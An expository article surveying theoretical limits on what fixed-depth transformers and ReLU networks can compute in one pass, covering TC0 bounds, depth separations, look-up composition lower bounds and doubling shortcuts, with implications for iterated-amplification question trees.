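TC0 ≠ NC1 was still unproved in early December 2026, though AI systems had settled many other open problems that year. Ran-Milo and colleagues call the separation widely believed. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August that no one has ruled out even TC0 = P.

The same difficulty arises for ordinary feed-forward networks with yes-or-no outputs. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) shows that proving even weak limits of this kind for them would also prove new limits on TC0 circuits. Nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound against general TC0 for any explicit problem of the kind researchers are looking for.

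The autumn's new results do not fill this gap. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that L = RL = BPL, which means that random choices do not let programs with logarithmic memory solve more problems, but it has no result on TC0 and NC1. VP ≠ VNP doesn't fill the gap either. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that this result doesn't even imply the corresponding statement for circuits made of logic gates, because those may be much more powerful than circuits that add and multiply.

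P ≠ NP was also still unproved, although Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expected a proof soon. A proof would show that satisfiability is not in TC0, but would not settle whether the word problem or circuit evaluation is.

Each exclusion in the table assumes only that two complexity classes differ. None depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. Under that hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables has a solution, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n/√log n), up to a constant in the exponent. That is still far too slow to make any of the classes in these exclusions equal, but many results about the time needed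 to solve particular problems assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

For deep enough trees, we can prove that one pass isn't sufficient. The proof compares how much memory the two computations need.

A program can evaluate a TC0 circuit by starting at the output gate and working backwards, one input at a time. At each level it has to remember which gate it is evaluating, which of that gate's inputs it has reached, and how many of them were 1. These numbers take O(log n) bits because the circuit has polynomial size. The number of levels is constant, so the total memory is also O(log n). The program doesn't have to store the circuit, since uniformity lets it recompute any part of the description as needed. Uniform TC0 therefore lies within L.

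L is strictly smaller than PSPACE by the space hierarchy theorem. In outline, a program with polynomial memory can take the source code of any program with logarithmic memory, simulate that program running on its own code, and give the opposite answer. It therefore disagrees with each logarithmic-memory program on at least one input.

Deciding whether the alternating formulas in the PSPACE row of the table are true is PSPACE-complete under reductions that need only logarithmic memory. If a fixed-depth transformer covered by the TC0 theorem could decide these formulas at every length in a single pass, the problem would be in L, and so would all of PSPACE, which is impossible. But a tree with n + 1 levels can decide a formula with n variables, as explained in the section on question trees. So no such transformer can match every tree with polynomially many levels, whatever its weights.

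Merrill and Sabharwal also show, without relying on a conjecture, that log-precision transformers can't compute the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s under a stricter form of uniformity. If the matrix records which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job that they can do.

The PSPACE argument assumes that one set of weights handles every input length. Training a separate network for each length could produce a non-uniform family, which the argument doesn't cover. The argument also uses a tree with exponentially many calls, which nobody could run in full, although iterated amplification is meant to approximate trees of that size. A tree with polynomially many calls, each taking polynomial time, can only solve problems in P. Showing that one pass can't match every such tree again requires TC0 ≠ P, which is unproved.

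Writing out intermediate steps helps, but only up to a point. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, under an idealised form of attention, transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. They can't do more, because polynomially many passes take only polynomial time. Polynomially many written steps are therefore enough, in principle, for any tree of polynomial size, but not for the formula tree unless P = PSPACE. They are also not enough for HCH with exponentially many levels, which reaches EXP according to *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, because P is provably smaller than EXP.

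### Shallow trees and short inputs

Many useful trees have only a few levels, and TC0 is too coarse a measure for those. If a tree has four levels, and each copy asks all its sub-questions at once and writes at most 384 tokens, the longest path has at most 1,536 forward passes. In a 60-layer model, that is at most 92,160 layers in sequence.

This number stays the same however long the question is. Joining a constant number of TC0 circuits end to end gives another TC0 circuit, so the whole tree is in TC0 as long as it makes polynomially many calls. Being in TC0 doesn't rule out a one-pass replacement, but it doesn't guarantee that 60 layers are enough either, because TC0 allows any constant depth, including 92,160. This argument doesn't cover a tree whose longest path grows with the question, such as one that summarizes a book in order, with each summary depending on the one before it.

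The exclusions apply as inputs grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal say that log-precision transformers may easily solve the excluded problems when n is small. For example, combining 1,000 rearrangements in pairs takes ten rounds, and a 60-layer model may have enough layers for that. The number of rounds grows with log n, so it eventually exceeds any fixed number of layers, but log n grows so slowly that the input may have to be very long before it does.

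The theorems also count a single wrong answer as a failure, so we need average-case results, such as the task ceilings of He and colleagues, to draw conclusions about typical questions.

### Adding width with filler tokens

TC0 is an upper limit, and an ordinary transformer may not be able to compute everything in it. On an input of n tokens, each attention head compares about n² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit could have n¹⁰ gates. Adding meaningless filler tokens can make up the difference by giving the network more positions to work with.

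In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The proof again uses idealised attention, in which each head averages over the positions with the highest score. It also relies on an older result that every problem in uniform TC0 can be written as a logical formula about positions in the text. Such a formula can use "for every position", "there is a position" and "for most pairs of positions".

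Suppose the question is whether most pairs of positions in a 100-token text hold the same token. The formula has two variables, i and j, so the construction adds 100² = 10,000 filler tokens, one for each pair. At the filler token for the pair (3, 8), the model uses attention to look up the tokens at positions 3 and 8 and compares them. A later layer averages the 10,000 results and checks whether more than half are matches. In general, a formula with k variables needs nᵏ filler tokens for a text of n tokens. The number of layers depends on how deeply the parts of the formula are nested, not on the length of the text.

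The match with TC0 holds for transformers of all fixed depths taken together. A problem with a more deeply nested formula can need more layers, so adding filler tokens to a single 60-layer model does not let it solve everything in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the match holds for several kinds of attention and model widths as long as precision grows with the input, and that constant precision gives AC0 instead. Merrill and Sabharwal say that attempts to use filler tokens in practice have had mixed results.

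Unlike the tokens in a chain of thought, filler tokens are all known in advance, so the network can process them together in one pass. This saves time, but no filler token carries a finished result back to the first layer. In a question tree, filler tokens could let the model work on thousands of independent sub-questions at once. They don't help with a sub-question that depends on an earlier answer if the model has already used all its layers to compute that answer.

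## Tasks that become far harder with fewer layers

A network with too few layers for a task can sometimes compensate with more width, either from filler tokens or from larger layers. But for certain tasks, removing a few layers, or even one, multiplies the width needed by an enormous factor. Theorems about such tasks are called depth separations. Several of them don't depend on unproved conjectures, unlike most of the exclusions that rely on TC0.

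The simplest examples concern feedforward networks, which have no attention. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

### Folding a line twenty times

The tent map turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 2x if x is at most 1/2, and into 2(1 − x) otherwise. Its graph rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, then falls in a straight line back to 0. Two ReLU units can compute it, since it equals 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

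Applying the map to its own output gives a graph with two tents. As x goes from 0 to 1, the first output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, and the second application produces one tent during the rise and another during the fall. Every further application doubles the number of tents. After 20 applications the graph has 524,288 tents, made up of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 straight pieces. A network with 20 hidden layers (the layers between input and output) can compute this function with only two units in each layer.

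We can find how many units a shallower network needs by counting the straight pieces its graph can have. A first hidden layer of w units can bend the graph in at most w places, which gives at most w + 1 pieces. Each unit in the second layer can add at most one bend to each existing piece, where the unit's weighted sum crosses zero. The second layer therefore multiplies the number of pieces by at most w + 1, as does each later layer of the same width, so L hidden layers give at most (w + 1)ᴸ pieces. To produce 2²⁰ pieces, a network with two hidden layers of equal width needs at least 1,023 units in each, since 1,024² = 2²⁰. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575 units.

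Allowing the network to approximate the tents doesn't help much. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each has at most 101² = 10,201 straight pieces, each of which can cross the height 1/2 only once, while the tents cross it about a million times. By a lemma from *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016), the network is on the wrong side of 1/2 throughout at least 49% of the intervals between crossings, which is hardly better than random guessing.

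Telgarsky's main theorem generalizes this. For every whole number k, a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units can compute a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. With k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network would need more than a million. With k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units, but the theorem shows only that a 10-layer network needs more than 1,024, so it doesn't establish that the deep network needs fewer units at that size. In a tighter version, restated in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the deep network's layer count is proportional to k² instead of k³.

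### Gentler functions

After 20 applications, the tent map is so steep that moving x by a millionth can change the output from 0 to 1. The output is above 1/2 when the 20th and 21st binary digits of x differ, so the network has to extract two digits from a single number. If the digits arrived as separate inputs, one hidden layer with two units could compare them. In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) make the related point that Telgarsky's construction uses continuous inputs in a way that has no counterpart for bits.

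In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) found a separation between networks with one and two hidden layers for a much gentler function. Its input is a point in d-dimensional space, given as a list of d numbers, and its output depends almost entirely on the point's distance from the origin. Two hidden layers can compute it with width proportional to d^(19/4). The first layer approximates the square of each number, and the second computes the output from the sum of these squares, which is the squared distance. With one hidden layer, the error stays above a fixed constant unless the width grows exponentially with d.

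The proof uses the fact that a unit in a single hidden layer responds to changes in only one direction. The waves that make up its output (its Fourier transform) therefore all lie along one line through the origin. The chosen input distribution thickens this line into a tube. A function of distance has waves equally in every direction, and in high dimensions the tubes miss almost all directions unless there are exponentially many of them. Eldan and Shamir leave the constants unspecified, so the theorem doesn't give the dimension at which the extra layer starts to help. A polynomial size can also be large, since d^(19/4) is about three billion at d = 100.

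A result proved for one kind of unit may not hold for another. AC0 circuits can't compute parity, but Eldan and Shamir point out that a network with one hidden layer can. Each hidden unit tests whether the input has at least a certain number of 1s (at least one, at least two, and so on), like the majority gates in the previous section, and the output adds the results with alternating signs. An input with three 1s gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd.

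We might expect similar theorems for three hidden layers against four, or ten against twenty. In 2020, Vardi and Shamir reported that despite much effort nobody had separated two hidden layers from any larger fixed number, and they explained why greater depths are so difficult. They count the output as a layer, so two hidden layers make depth 3. Under mild assumptions, a proof that some function needs more than depth k, for k of at least 4, would also separate threshold circuits of depth k − 2 from deeper ones. (Threshold circuits consist of gates that test whether a weighted sum is large enough, and they are the circuits behind TC0.)

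Their method rebuilds a network as a somewhat deeper one with moderate weights, in which most layers form a threshold circuit. If a shallower circuit could replace that part, a shallower network could compute the same function. Proving that a function needs a deep network would therefore also prove that some threshold circuit needs to be deep, which complexity theorists have long tried to do. From depth 4 upwards, the usual proof methods face an added obstacle, because they would also break pseudorandom functions that these circuits can probably compute.

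*Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar barrier for size. Suppose someone proved that a function of d inputs, easy to compute and not too steep, needs a network larger than about d log² d. This would also prove that some problem in P has no threshold circuit of linear size, which is a long-standing open question. The barrier does not apply to the repeated tent map, because the map's steepness grows exponentially.

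### Looking up one fact and then another

Vardi and Shamir's barrier applies to plain ReLU networks and may not apply to other designs. Researchers can prove lower bounds for transformers another way, by using the limit on how much information positions can exchange in each layer.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, which means looking up one fact and using it to look up another. The prompt lists the values of a function g, such as each person's mother, and of a function f, such as each person's profession. The model must then find f(g(x)), such as the profession of John's mother. Suppose each list has n entries and a single attention layer has H heads, each outputting d numbers of p bits. Peng and colleagues proved that the layer can't answer every such question correctly if H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂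 n.

Their proof divides the prompt among three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows x and has to answer. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace can send g(x), say Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question will be about Helen, so her message has to let Xavier work out f for any of the n people. There are nⁿ possible functions f, so she needs n log₂ n bits to identify hers. If she sends fewer, at least two different functions lead to the same message. Those functions give different professions for at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier can't tell which answer is right.

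An attention layer has the same problem. At the query position, each head outputs a weighted average, which is one sum over the tokens divided by another. Faye's tokens contribute d numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator, so she could replace them with a message of (d + 1)p bits per head. If the layer always answered correctly, she would need to send only H(d + 1)p bits, which is too few.

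This limit applies at close to realistic sizes. A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number passes on 66,048 bits, so the limit applies from about 5,300 entries. With 10,000 entries and random functions, the layer gets at least 16% of the questions wrong. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) uses another argument to give limits for one layer that hold even if p is infinite.

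A second layer removes the difficulty. The query's position can fetch "Helen" in the first layer and look up her profession in the second.

### One look-up after another

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first limit of this kind for any fixed number of layers, and their proof relies on no unproven conjecture.

Their task, L-step sequential composition, adds a new piece of the query at every step after the first. For example, when L = 2, a prompt might start with a long list of who holds each post at each club, followed by a shorter list of the club in each town. It then gives a town, Leeds, and a post, treasurer. The answer is the treasurer of the club in Leeds.

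In general, the prompt lists the tables z_L, …, z₁, then a starting value i₀, then a query with parts w₁, w₂ and so on. The first step computes i₁ = z₁(i₀), the second i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), the third i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂), and the answer is i_L. The table for the last step, z_L, comes first in the prompt and is by far the largest.

Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with L layers can't solve this task if

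Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt. Hdp is roughly the number of bits that one position can take in per layer.

The proof models the transformer as a conversation, with one round per layer, between players who each hold one part of the prompt. In every round, a player can question all the players who hold earlier parts and get short replies. The earlier players keep no record of the questions, because a position in such a transformer can't receive information from later positions.

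The proof tracks what the players near the end of the prompt can't yet know. Suppose that after two rounds they have received the same replies for many versions of the table z₂. In the third round, their questions to the players with z₃ and larger tables can't depend on which of these versions is in the prompt. Neither can the replies, since those players come before z₂ and remember nothing about it. Because the replies are short and the same for all these versions of z₂, they reveal little about tables as large as z₃. The later players therefore still can't tell many versions of z₃ apart, and the same argument applies to the next table.

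After L rounds, many versions of the largest table z_L have produced the same replies. The question could still be about any of many entries in z_L, depending on the query and the smaller tables. Too many versions remain for them all to agree on these entries, so two versions must differ on at least one. When the question is about that entry, the last player gives the same answer for both versions and is wrong for one of them.

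One more layer is enough. For the treasurer question, the last position fetches "Leeds" in the first layer, the name of the club in the second and the treasurer in the third. Each look-up takes one attention head. Every table entry includes its address in binary, and the head compares all the addresses with the target address. A single mismatched bit lowers the score by about log² n, or roughly 400 for a million tokens. Attention weights fall exponentially as the score drops, so almost all the weight goes to the right entry. H stays constant, while d and p grow only as powers of log n.

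A single layer is also enough if the model writes a chain of thought with about L steps, one for each look-up. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar construction, in a different formal model, for following a chain of pointers with one written token per pointer. Peng and colleagues proved that for a long enough chain of look-ups in a table of n entries, a one-layer transformer must write a number of tokens at least proportional to √(n/(Hdp)).

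### How far the theorem reaches

For L = 2 and a prompt of a million tokens, the bound is 1,000,000^(1/256), or about 1.06. H, d and p are whole numbers, so the theorem excludes only a two-layer transformer with one head, one number per head and one bit per number. The layer with 32 heads described earlier has Hdp = 65,536. The theorem would exclude two such layers only if the prompt had at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, a number with 1,234 digits.

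A position also needs about log₂ n bits to store its own place in a prompt of n tokens. If we require at least that many bits, the theorem excludes no two-layer transformer until the prompt is longer than about 10⁸⁸⁸ tokens, so it doesn't constrain the sizes of real models.

The theorem shows that Hdp must grow as a power of n with L layers, while growth as a power of log n is enough with L + 1 layers. The tiny exponent on n may come more from the method of proof than from the task. Peng and colleagues note that communication arguments tend to overestimate what the model can do, because they allow each player to encode a message in the best possible way. Attention can send only particular sums, which encode a table poorly. Real transformers may therefore fail on much shorter prompts than the theorem guarantees, but only experiments can show at what length.

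### The order of the prompt

The proof depends on causal masking, the rule that a position can use only itself and earlier positions. Most current language models are decoders, which are transformers with this rule. In an encoder, such as the older model BERT, every position can use every other. Chen and colleagues show that an encoder of small width needs at most 2 log₂ L + 1 layers for the same task, because each layer can double the number of combined steps. For L = 64, that is 13 layers, compared with 65 in the decoder construction.

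The encoder has this advantage because its table entries can attend to the query. They can receive the information that the question is about treasurers at the start, then combine with one another before the last position retrieves anything. In a decoder, the entries come before the query, so their processing can't depend on which post matters.

A user could remove this obstacle by putting the query at the start of the prompt. The tables are already in reverse order of use, so each entry could look up its continuation in an earlier table, and a decoder could use the same doubling. The lower bound therefore depends on the documents coming first and the question last, which is a common arrangement.

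Proving a similar limit for encoders would be much harder. Chen and colleagues show that an encoder can simulate circuits whose gates respond only to the number of 1s they receive, using six layers per circuit level. A proof that 18-layer encoders need Hdp to grow as a power of n for some task would therefore also give a new limit on three-level circuits of this kind. Complexity theorists have no useful limits for those circuits, even when the number of wires is only proportional to n.

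### Newer bounds

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to hybrid models such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, which replace many of their attention layers with linear attention. A linear-attention layer needs less compute because it reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. On the two-step task, one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear layers still fails if the prompt is long enough, while three full-attention layers succeed. The number of layers alone is therefore a poor measure of how many dependent look-ups a model can do. The bound on Hdp is even smaller than in the original theorem, and Ye and colleagues say that its practical implications still need testing.

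State-space models, such as Mamba, rely entirely on running summaries, and the known limit for them is much stronger. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the task in which the prompt gives a starting value and then the tables, each with N entries, in the order they are used. A model with L layers can compose L + 3 functions only if d²p is at least proportional to N/L³, where d is the number of values in the summary and p is the number of bits per value. With L + 4 layers, d = 1 is enough, and p only has to grow as log N.

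For L = 2 and N = 10 million, N/L³ is 1.25 million. A summary with d = 128 and p = 16 has d²p = 262,144. The two numbers are of similar size, but the theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this comparison doesn't prove that such a model fails.

Zubić and colleagues also found that their bound still applies when the model writes a chain of thought after the prompt. A transformer can look back at any table while it writes, but a state-space model has only its summary of what it read. If the model can write one token after each token it reads, a single layer is enough for any number of functions, because it can use each result as it reads the next table.

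*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) uses an older theorem by Viola and Wigderson about players who speak in a fixed order. For a fixed number q of functions, the players must exchange at least c · n^(1/q) bits, where c is an unspecified constant. With three functions and n = 1,000,000, the minimum is 100c bits.

None of these results improves the exponent for ordinary decoders. In August 2026, *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues) still relied on the bound by Chen and colleagues to compare transformers with shallow quantum circuits. It observes that nearly all known techniques for proving limits on the width of transformers use communication arguments.

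### Question trees that pass on one answer

In some question trees, each level passes one short answer to the next. For example, the overseer asks for the club in Leeds, uses the answer to ask for the club's treasurer, and continues for L look-ups in the prompt's documents. Chen and colleagues studied this task, which has a serial depth of L look-ups. If the question comes after the documents, a decoder with L + 1 layers can match this tree, but no decoder with L layers and small width can do so on long enough prompts, however it is trained.

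The PSPACE argument in the previous section also needed no conjecture, but it used a tree with exponentially many calls, whereas this tree has only L. The new limit is weaker, though, because it doesn't rule out wide networks. For any fixed L, the task is in TC0. Chen and colleagues also allow the feed-forward sub-layer to compute any function, so even a single layer could solve the task if it were wide enough to bring the whole prompt to the last position. Their bound limits only how quickly information can move between positions.

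In iterated amplification, the top question may be a single sentence, and the facts may be in the model's weights. A model with moderate width can use its first layer to bring a short question to the last position, so these arguments give no useful limit. The distilled model may also be able to memorise finished answers. If the clubs and their officers never change, 1,000 towns and 20 posts allow only 20,000 questions, and the model can learn each answer without doing look-ups in sequence. Longer chains make this impractical, because 1,000 starting points and three later choices among 1,000 options each allow 10¹² questions.

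The theorems are also hard to apply when the levels pass on more than a name or a number. Any computation in stages is a composition of functions, but Zubić and colleagues warn that writing those functions out as tables can make the input exponentially larger than the original working memory. This would happen with the summaries in the book tree. Their bound applies to another problem only if we can convert composition into that problem without changing the order of the text or greatly increasing the sizes involved.

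For trees with short answers, the constructions suggest a rough limit on how many dependent steps fit in one pass. If each look-up takes one layer, a 60-layer decoder can do 59 look-ups, since one layer is needed to fetch the starting value. If each sub-question takes ten layers, the decoder can answer only six dependent sub-questions, unless it can combine some of the steps.

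## When a long computation can be shortened

Some chains of dependent steps can be combined in this way, and the number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Lists of rearrangements, the standard candidate for a problem outside TC0, are an example. Write a rearrangement of five objects as five digits, where the first digit is the new place of the object in place 1, the second is the new place of the object in place 2, and so on. Then 21345 swaps the first two objects, and 54321 reverses the row. A list of eight shrinks like this:

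| Stage | Rearrangements left |
|---|---|
| Start | 21345, 13245, 12435, 12354, 23451, 21345, 54321, 13245 |
| After round 1 | 31245, 12534, 13452, 54231 |
| After round 2 | 51234, 52314 |
| After round 3 | 45231 |

Round 1 combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs. In the first pair, 21345 moves the object in place 1 to place 2, and 13245 moves whatever is in place 2 to place 3, so the combined rearrangement starts with 3. The other four digits follow in the same way. No pair depends on another, so four processors can do the whole round at once. Round 2 combines the four results in pairs, and round 3 combines the last two to give the answer. This method, called doubling, takes three rounds, while working from left to right takes seven steps.

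Doubling requires storing more information. Someone following a single object from left to right only has to remember one digit. With doubling, the processors combine the second half of the list before they know where the first half will leave that object, so they have to record a result for each of the five places it could be. In general, a process with q possible states needs a table of q entries for every stretch of steps.

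Doubling therefore helps only if several steps combine into a summary no larger than a single step. Suppose each step multiplies a number by one constant and adds another. Then x → ax + b followed by x → cx + d is the same as x → acx + (bc + d), which again has two constants. But if each step squares the number and adds a constant, x → x² + a followed by x → x² + b gives x⁴ + 2ax² + a² + b. After 20 steps, the combined formula contains powers of x up to 1,048,576, and writing it out is far more work than taking the 20 steps.

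### Shortcuts for finite automata

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, reads one symbol at a time and moves to its next state by a fixed rule. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can simulate T steps of any such automaton with a number of layers proportional to log T. The transformer represents each step as a table that lists the next state for every current state, then repeatedly combines neighbouring tables, doubling the number of steps each table covers. For an automaton with q states, the construction uses feed-forward sub-layers of width proportional to q².

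A network can simulate many automata with a constant number of layers, however long the input. For example, any rearrangement of three objects on the corners of a triangle is a turn by some number of thirds of a circle, possibly followed by flipping the triangle over. After an odd number of flips, a clockwise turn acts as an anticlockwise one. A network can therefore combine any number of moves in two stages. It first counts the flips before each turn, then adds up the turns, subtracting those that follow an odd number of flips.

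The general version relies on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows that every finite automaton can be built from simple parts. If those parts are all memory cells and counters that wrap around like a clock, the automaton is called solvable, and the number of layers depends on q but not on T. The width in this construction can grow more than exponentially with q. An automaton that tracks rearrangements of five objects has a part that can't be built from such cells and counters, so a constant number of layers could handle it only if TC0 = NC1.

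*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) translates these types of automaton into operations on the variables of a computer program. The numbers of layers assume a fixed set of variables and values, and idealised attention:

| Update | Example | Layers for T updates |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | Constant |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Constant |
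| Increment, wrapping round at a maximum | x = x + 5 | Constant |
| Swap, among five or more variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | Proportional to log T |

Liu, Ash and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random inputs of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the one that tracks rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new inputs from the same distribution, though individual runs were unstable.

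The learned shortcuts were less accurate on inputs unlike the training data. For parity, the training inputs had roughly equal numbers of 1s and 0s, and accuracy fell when the proportion changed. The networks had probably learned to count the 1s and then look up whether that count was odd, which fails for counts they had rarely seen. Accuracy also fell on longer inputs. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state one symbol at a time, had neither problem. Transformers avoided both when they wrote out every state and gave more weight to recent tokens, but that again required all T steps.

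Another of these experiments is closer to distillation on questions and final answers, which hides every intermediate state. The researchers hid some of the intermediate states from the training data for the five-object task. As they hid more, the transformers could fail to find a good solution, while the LSTM still learned the task.

The 2026 benchmark showed similar weaknesses at a larger scale. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on inputs with 8 to 256 updates, learned the write-once and overwrite tasks at those lengths but lost accuracy on longer inputs. They didn't fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on write-once and overwrite tasks but fell to chance on increments and swaps once the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

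### Following a chain of pointers

The look-up task in the previous section needs about one decoder layer per step. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a similar task that a decoder can do in fewer layers than steps. In k-hop lookup, the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token just after it, and does this k times. In the text baebcabebdea, the model starts at the final a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c.

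Each hop depends only on earlier text, so all positions can find their first hop at the same time. Each position then reads the hop stored at the place it points to, which tells it where two hops lead. The next layer gives four hops, and the one after that gives eight. A decoder can do k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers and one attention head per layer, which is 11 layers for k = 1,000. This doubling didn't work for the treasurer example because each later step also needed part of the question, which came at the end of the prompt.

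Sanford and colleagues also gave evidence that a much shallower network can't do this. They showed that a transformer and a group of small computers that exchange messages in rounds can simulate each other, with the computers using a few rounds for each layer. According to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, if each computer has much less memory than the size of the input, the group needs a number of rounds at least proportional to log N to tell whether N points form one ring or two rings of half the size. Every point has two neighbours in both cases, so a small part of the input doesn't reveal the answer. If the conjecture is true, a transformer whose width grows more slowly than k needs a number of layers at least proportional to log k. The result covers values of k that grow as a power of the text's length, up to its square root.

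Trained networks matched the formula closely. On texts of 100 letters, four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16. The attention patterns also resembled the pointers in the construction.

### How many layers the shortcuts need

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) works out how many layers a transformer needs for two such problems. The first is running any given finite automaton on n symbols. At each level of the doubling tree, half of the positions that still hold a result use a lookup table to combine it with the result to their left, then store the combined result. This takes four layers per level, for a total of 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5. A version that repeats one block of eight layers needs 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9.

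The second problem is graph connectivity, which asks whether any path leads from one point to another in a network of n points. After ℓ doublings, the transformer knows for every pair (i, j) whether a path of at most 2^ℓ links leads from i to j. To double the length, one layer considers every possible midpoint k and checks whether known paths lead from i to k and from k to j. The next layer checks whether any midpoint worked. Each doubling therefore takes two layers. Setting up the table and reading out the answer take another 18, so d layers are enough if

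18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ d.

| Layers | Longest input for any finite automaton | Largest network for connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 symbols | 128 points |
| 80 | 262,144 symbols | 2.1 billion points |

Merrill and Sabharwal give the limits for automata as 107 and 440,000 symbols, but these figures leave out the rounding in their formula. With rounding, an input of 107 symbols needs seven levels and therefore 33 layers.

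Context length limits the connectivity construction more than depth does. The construction needs a filler token for every combination of i, k and j, which comes to n³ tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. A million-token context window has room for a network of only 99 points, which 32 layers already cover, so an 80-layer model would be no better without a much longer context window. The construction also uses some attention heads that attend to later positions, which ordinary decoders don't have.

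More width is a poor substitute for these layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 if its width grows at most polynomially in n. Under the usual conjectures, such a transformer would need width that grows faster than any polynomial to solve either problem at every length.

A chain of thought with about log n tokens doesn't get beyond TC0 either, because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. With a vocabulary of v tokens, there are v^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ v) chains of length log₂ n, which is polynomial in n. But for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about n¹⁷ chains, and the circuit would be far too large to build. A short chain can therefore still be useful in practice.

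Merrill and Sabharwal then trained transformers on the A5 version of the rearrangement task, with 100 million lists of up to 1,024 rearrangements. They recorded the longest list, n, on which the best model still reached 95% accuracy. With d layers of width 512, the results fitted

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

so about five more layers doubled the length. With six layers of width w, they fitted

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7,

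so doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements. By the first formula, 24 layers can handle a list of about 313. By the second, a six-layer model would have to double its width about 39 times beyond 1,024 to do the same, though that is far outside the range they tested.

The theoretical construction guarantees only 16 rearrangements with 24 layers, so the trained networks used their layers more efficiently at this size. The standard for the trained networks was also easier, since the theorem requires every answer to be right.

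### Whether training finds the shortcut

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internal values of language models trained on lists of rearrangements. They ran a model on a list with a changed first item, then restored some of its internal values from a run on the original list. Doing this at different layers and positions showed how far information about the first item had travelled. The distance doubled at each layer, as expected if the model used doubling, whereas a model working from left to right would have moved the information one place per layer. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, then used doubling for the rest. This second method was less reliable on long lists. Which method a model learned varied unpredictably between training runs.

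Whether a network learns a shortcut can depend on its training data. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025), the task alternates k shuffles given in the prompt with k hidden shuffles that the network has to store in its weights. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can perform this task when k is a power of two. But if the training data contains only full-length examples, learning the hidden shuffles takes data or computation exponential in k. This bound applies to statistical query methods, a common theoretical model of gradient-based training. If the data also includes chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, the requirement becomes polynomial in k, whether the short chains come first or all lengths are mixed together.

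That is encouraging for iterated amplification, because its training data includes the sub-questions. But the result is about shorter versions of the same task, and the sub-questions in a real tree may differ a lot from the question they help answer.

Training examples that are too deep for the network can also do harm. Ye, Fu and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2026). Each of its layers can join three known paths into one. With L layers and no negative weights, the model can determine which points in a graph are connected if the shortest path between any two connected points has at most 3^L links (nine for a two-layer model), but not in general if the path is longer.

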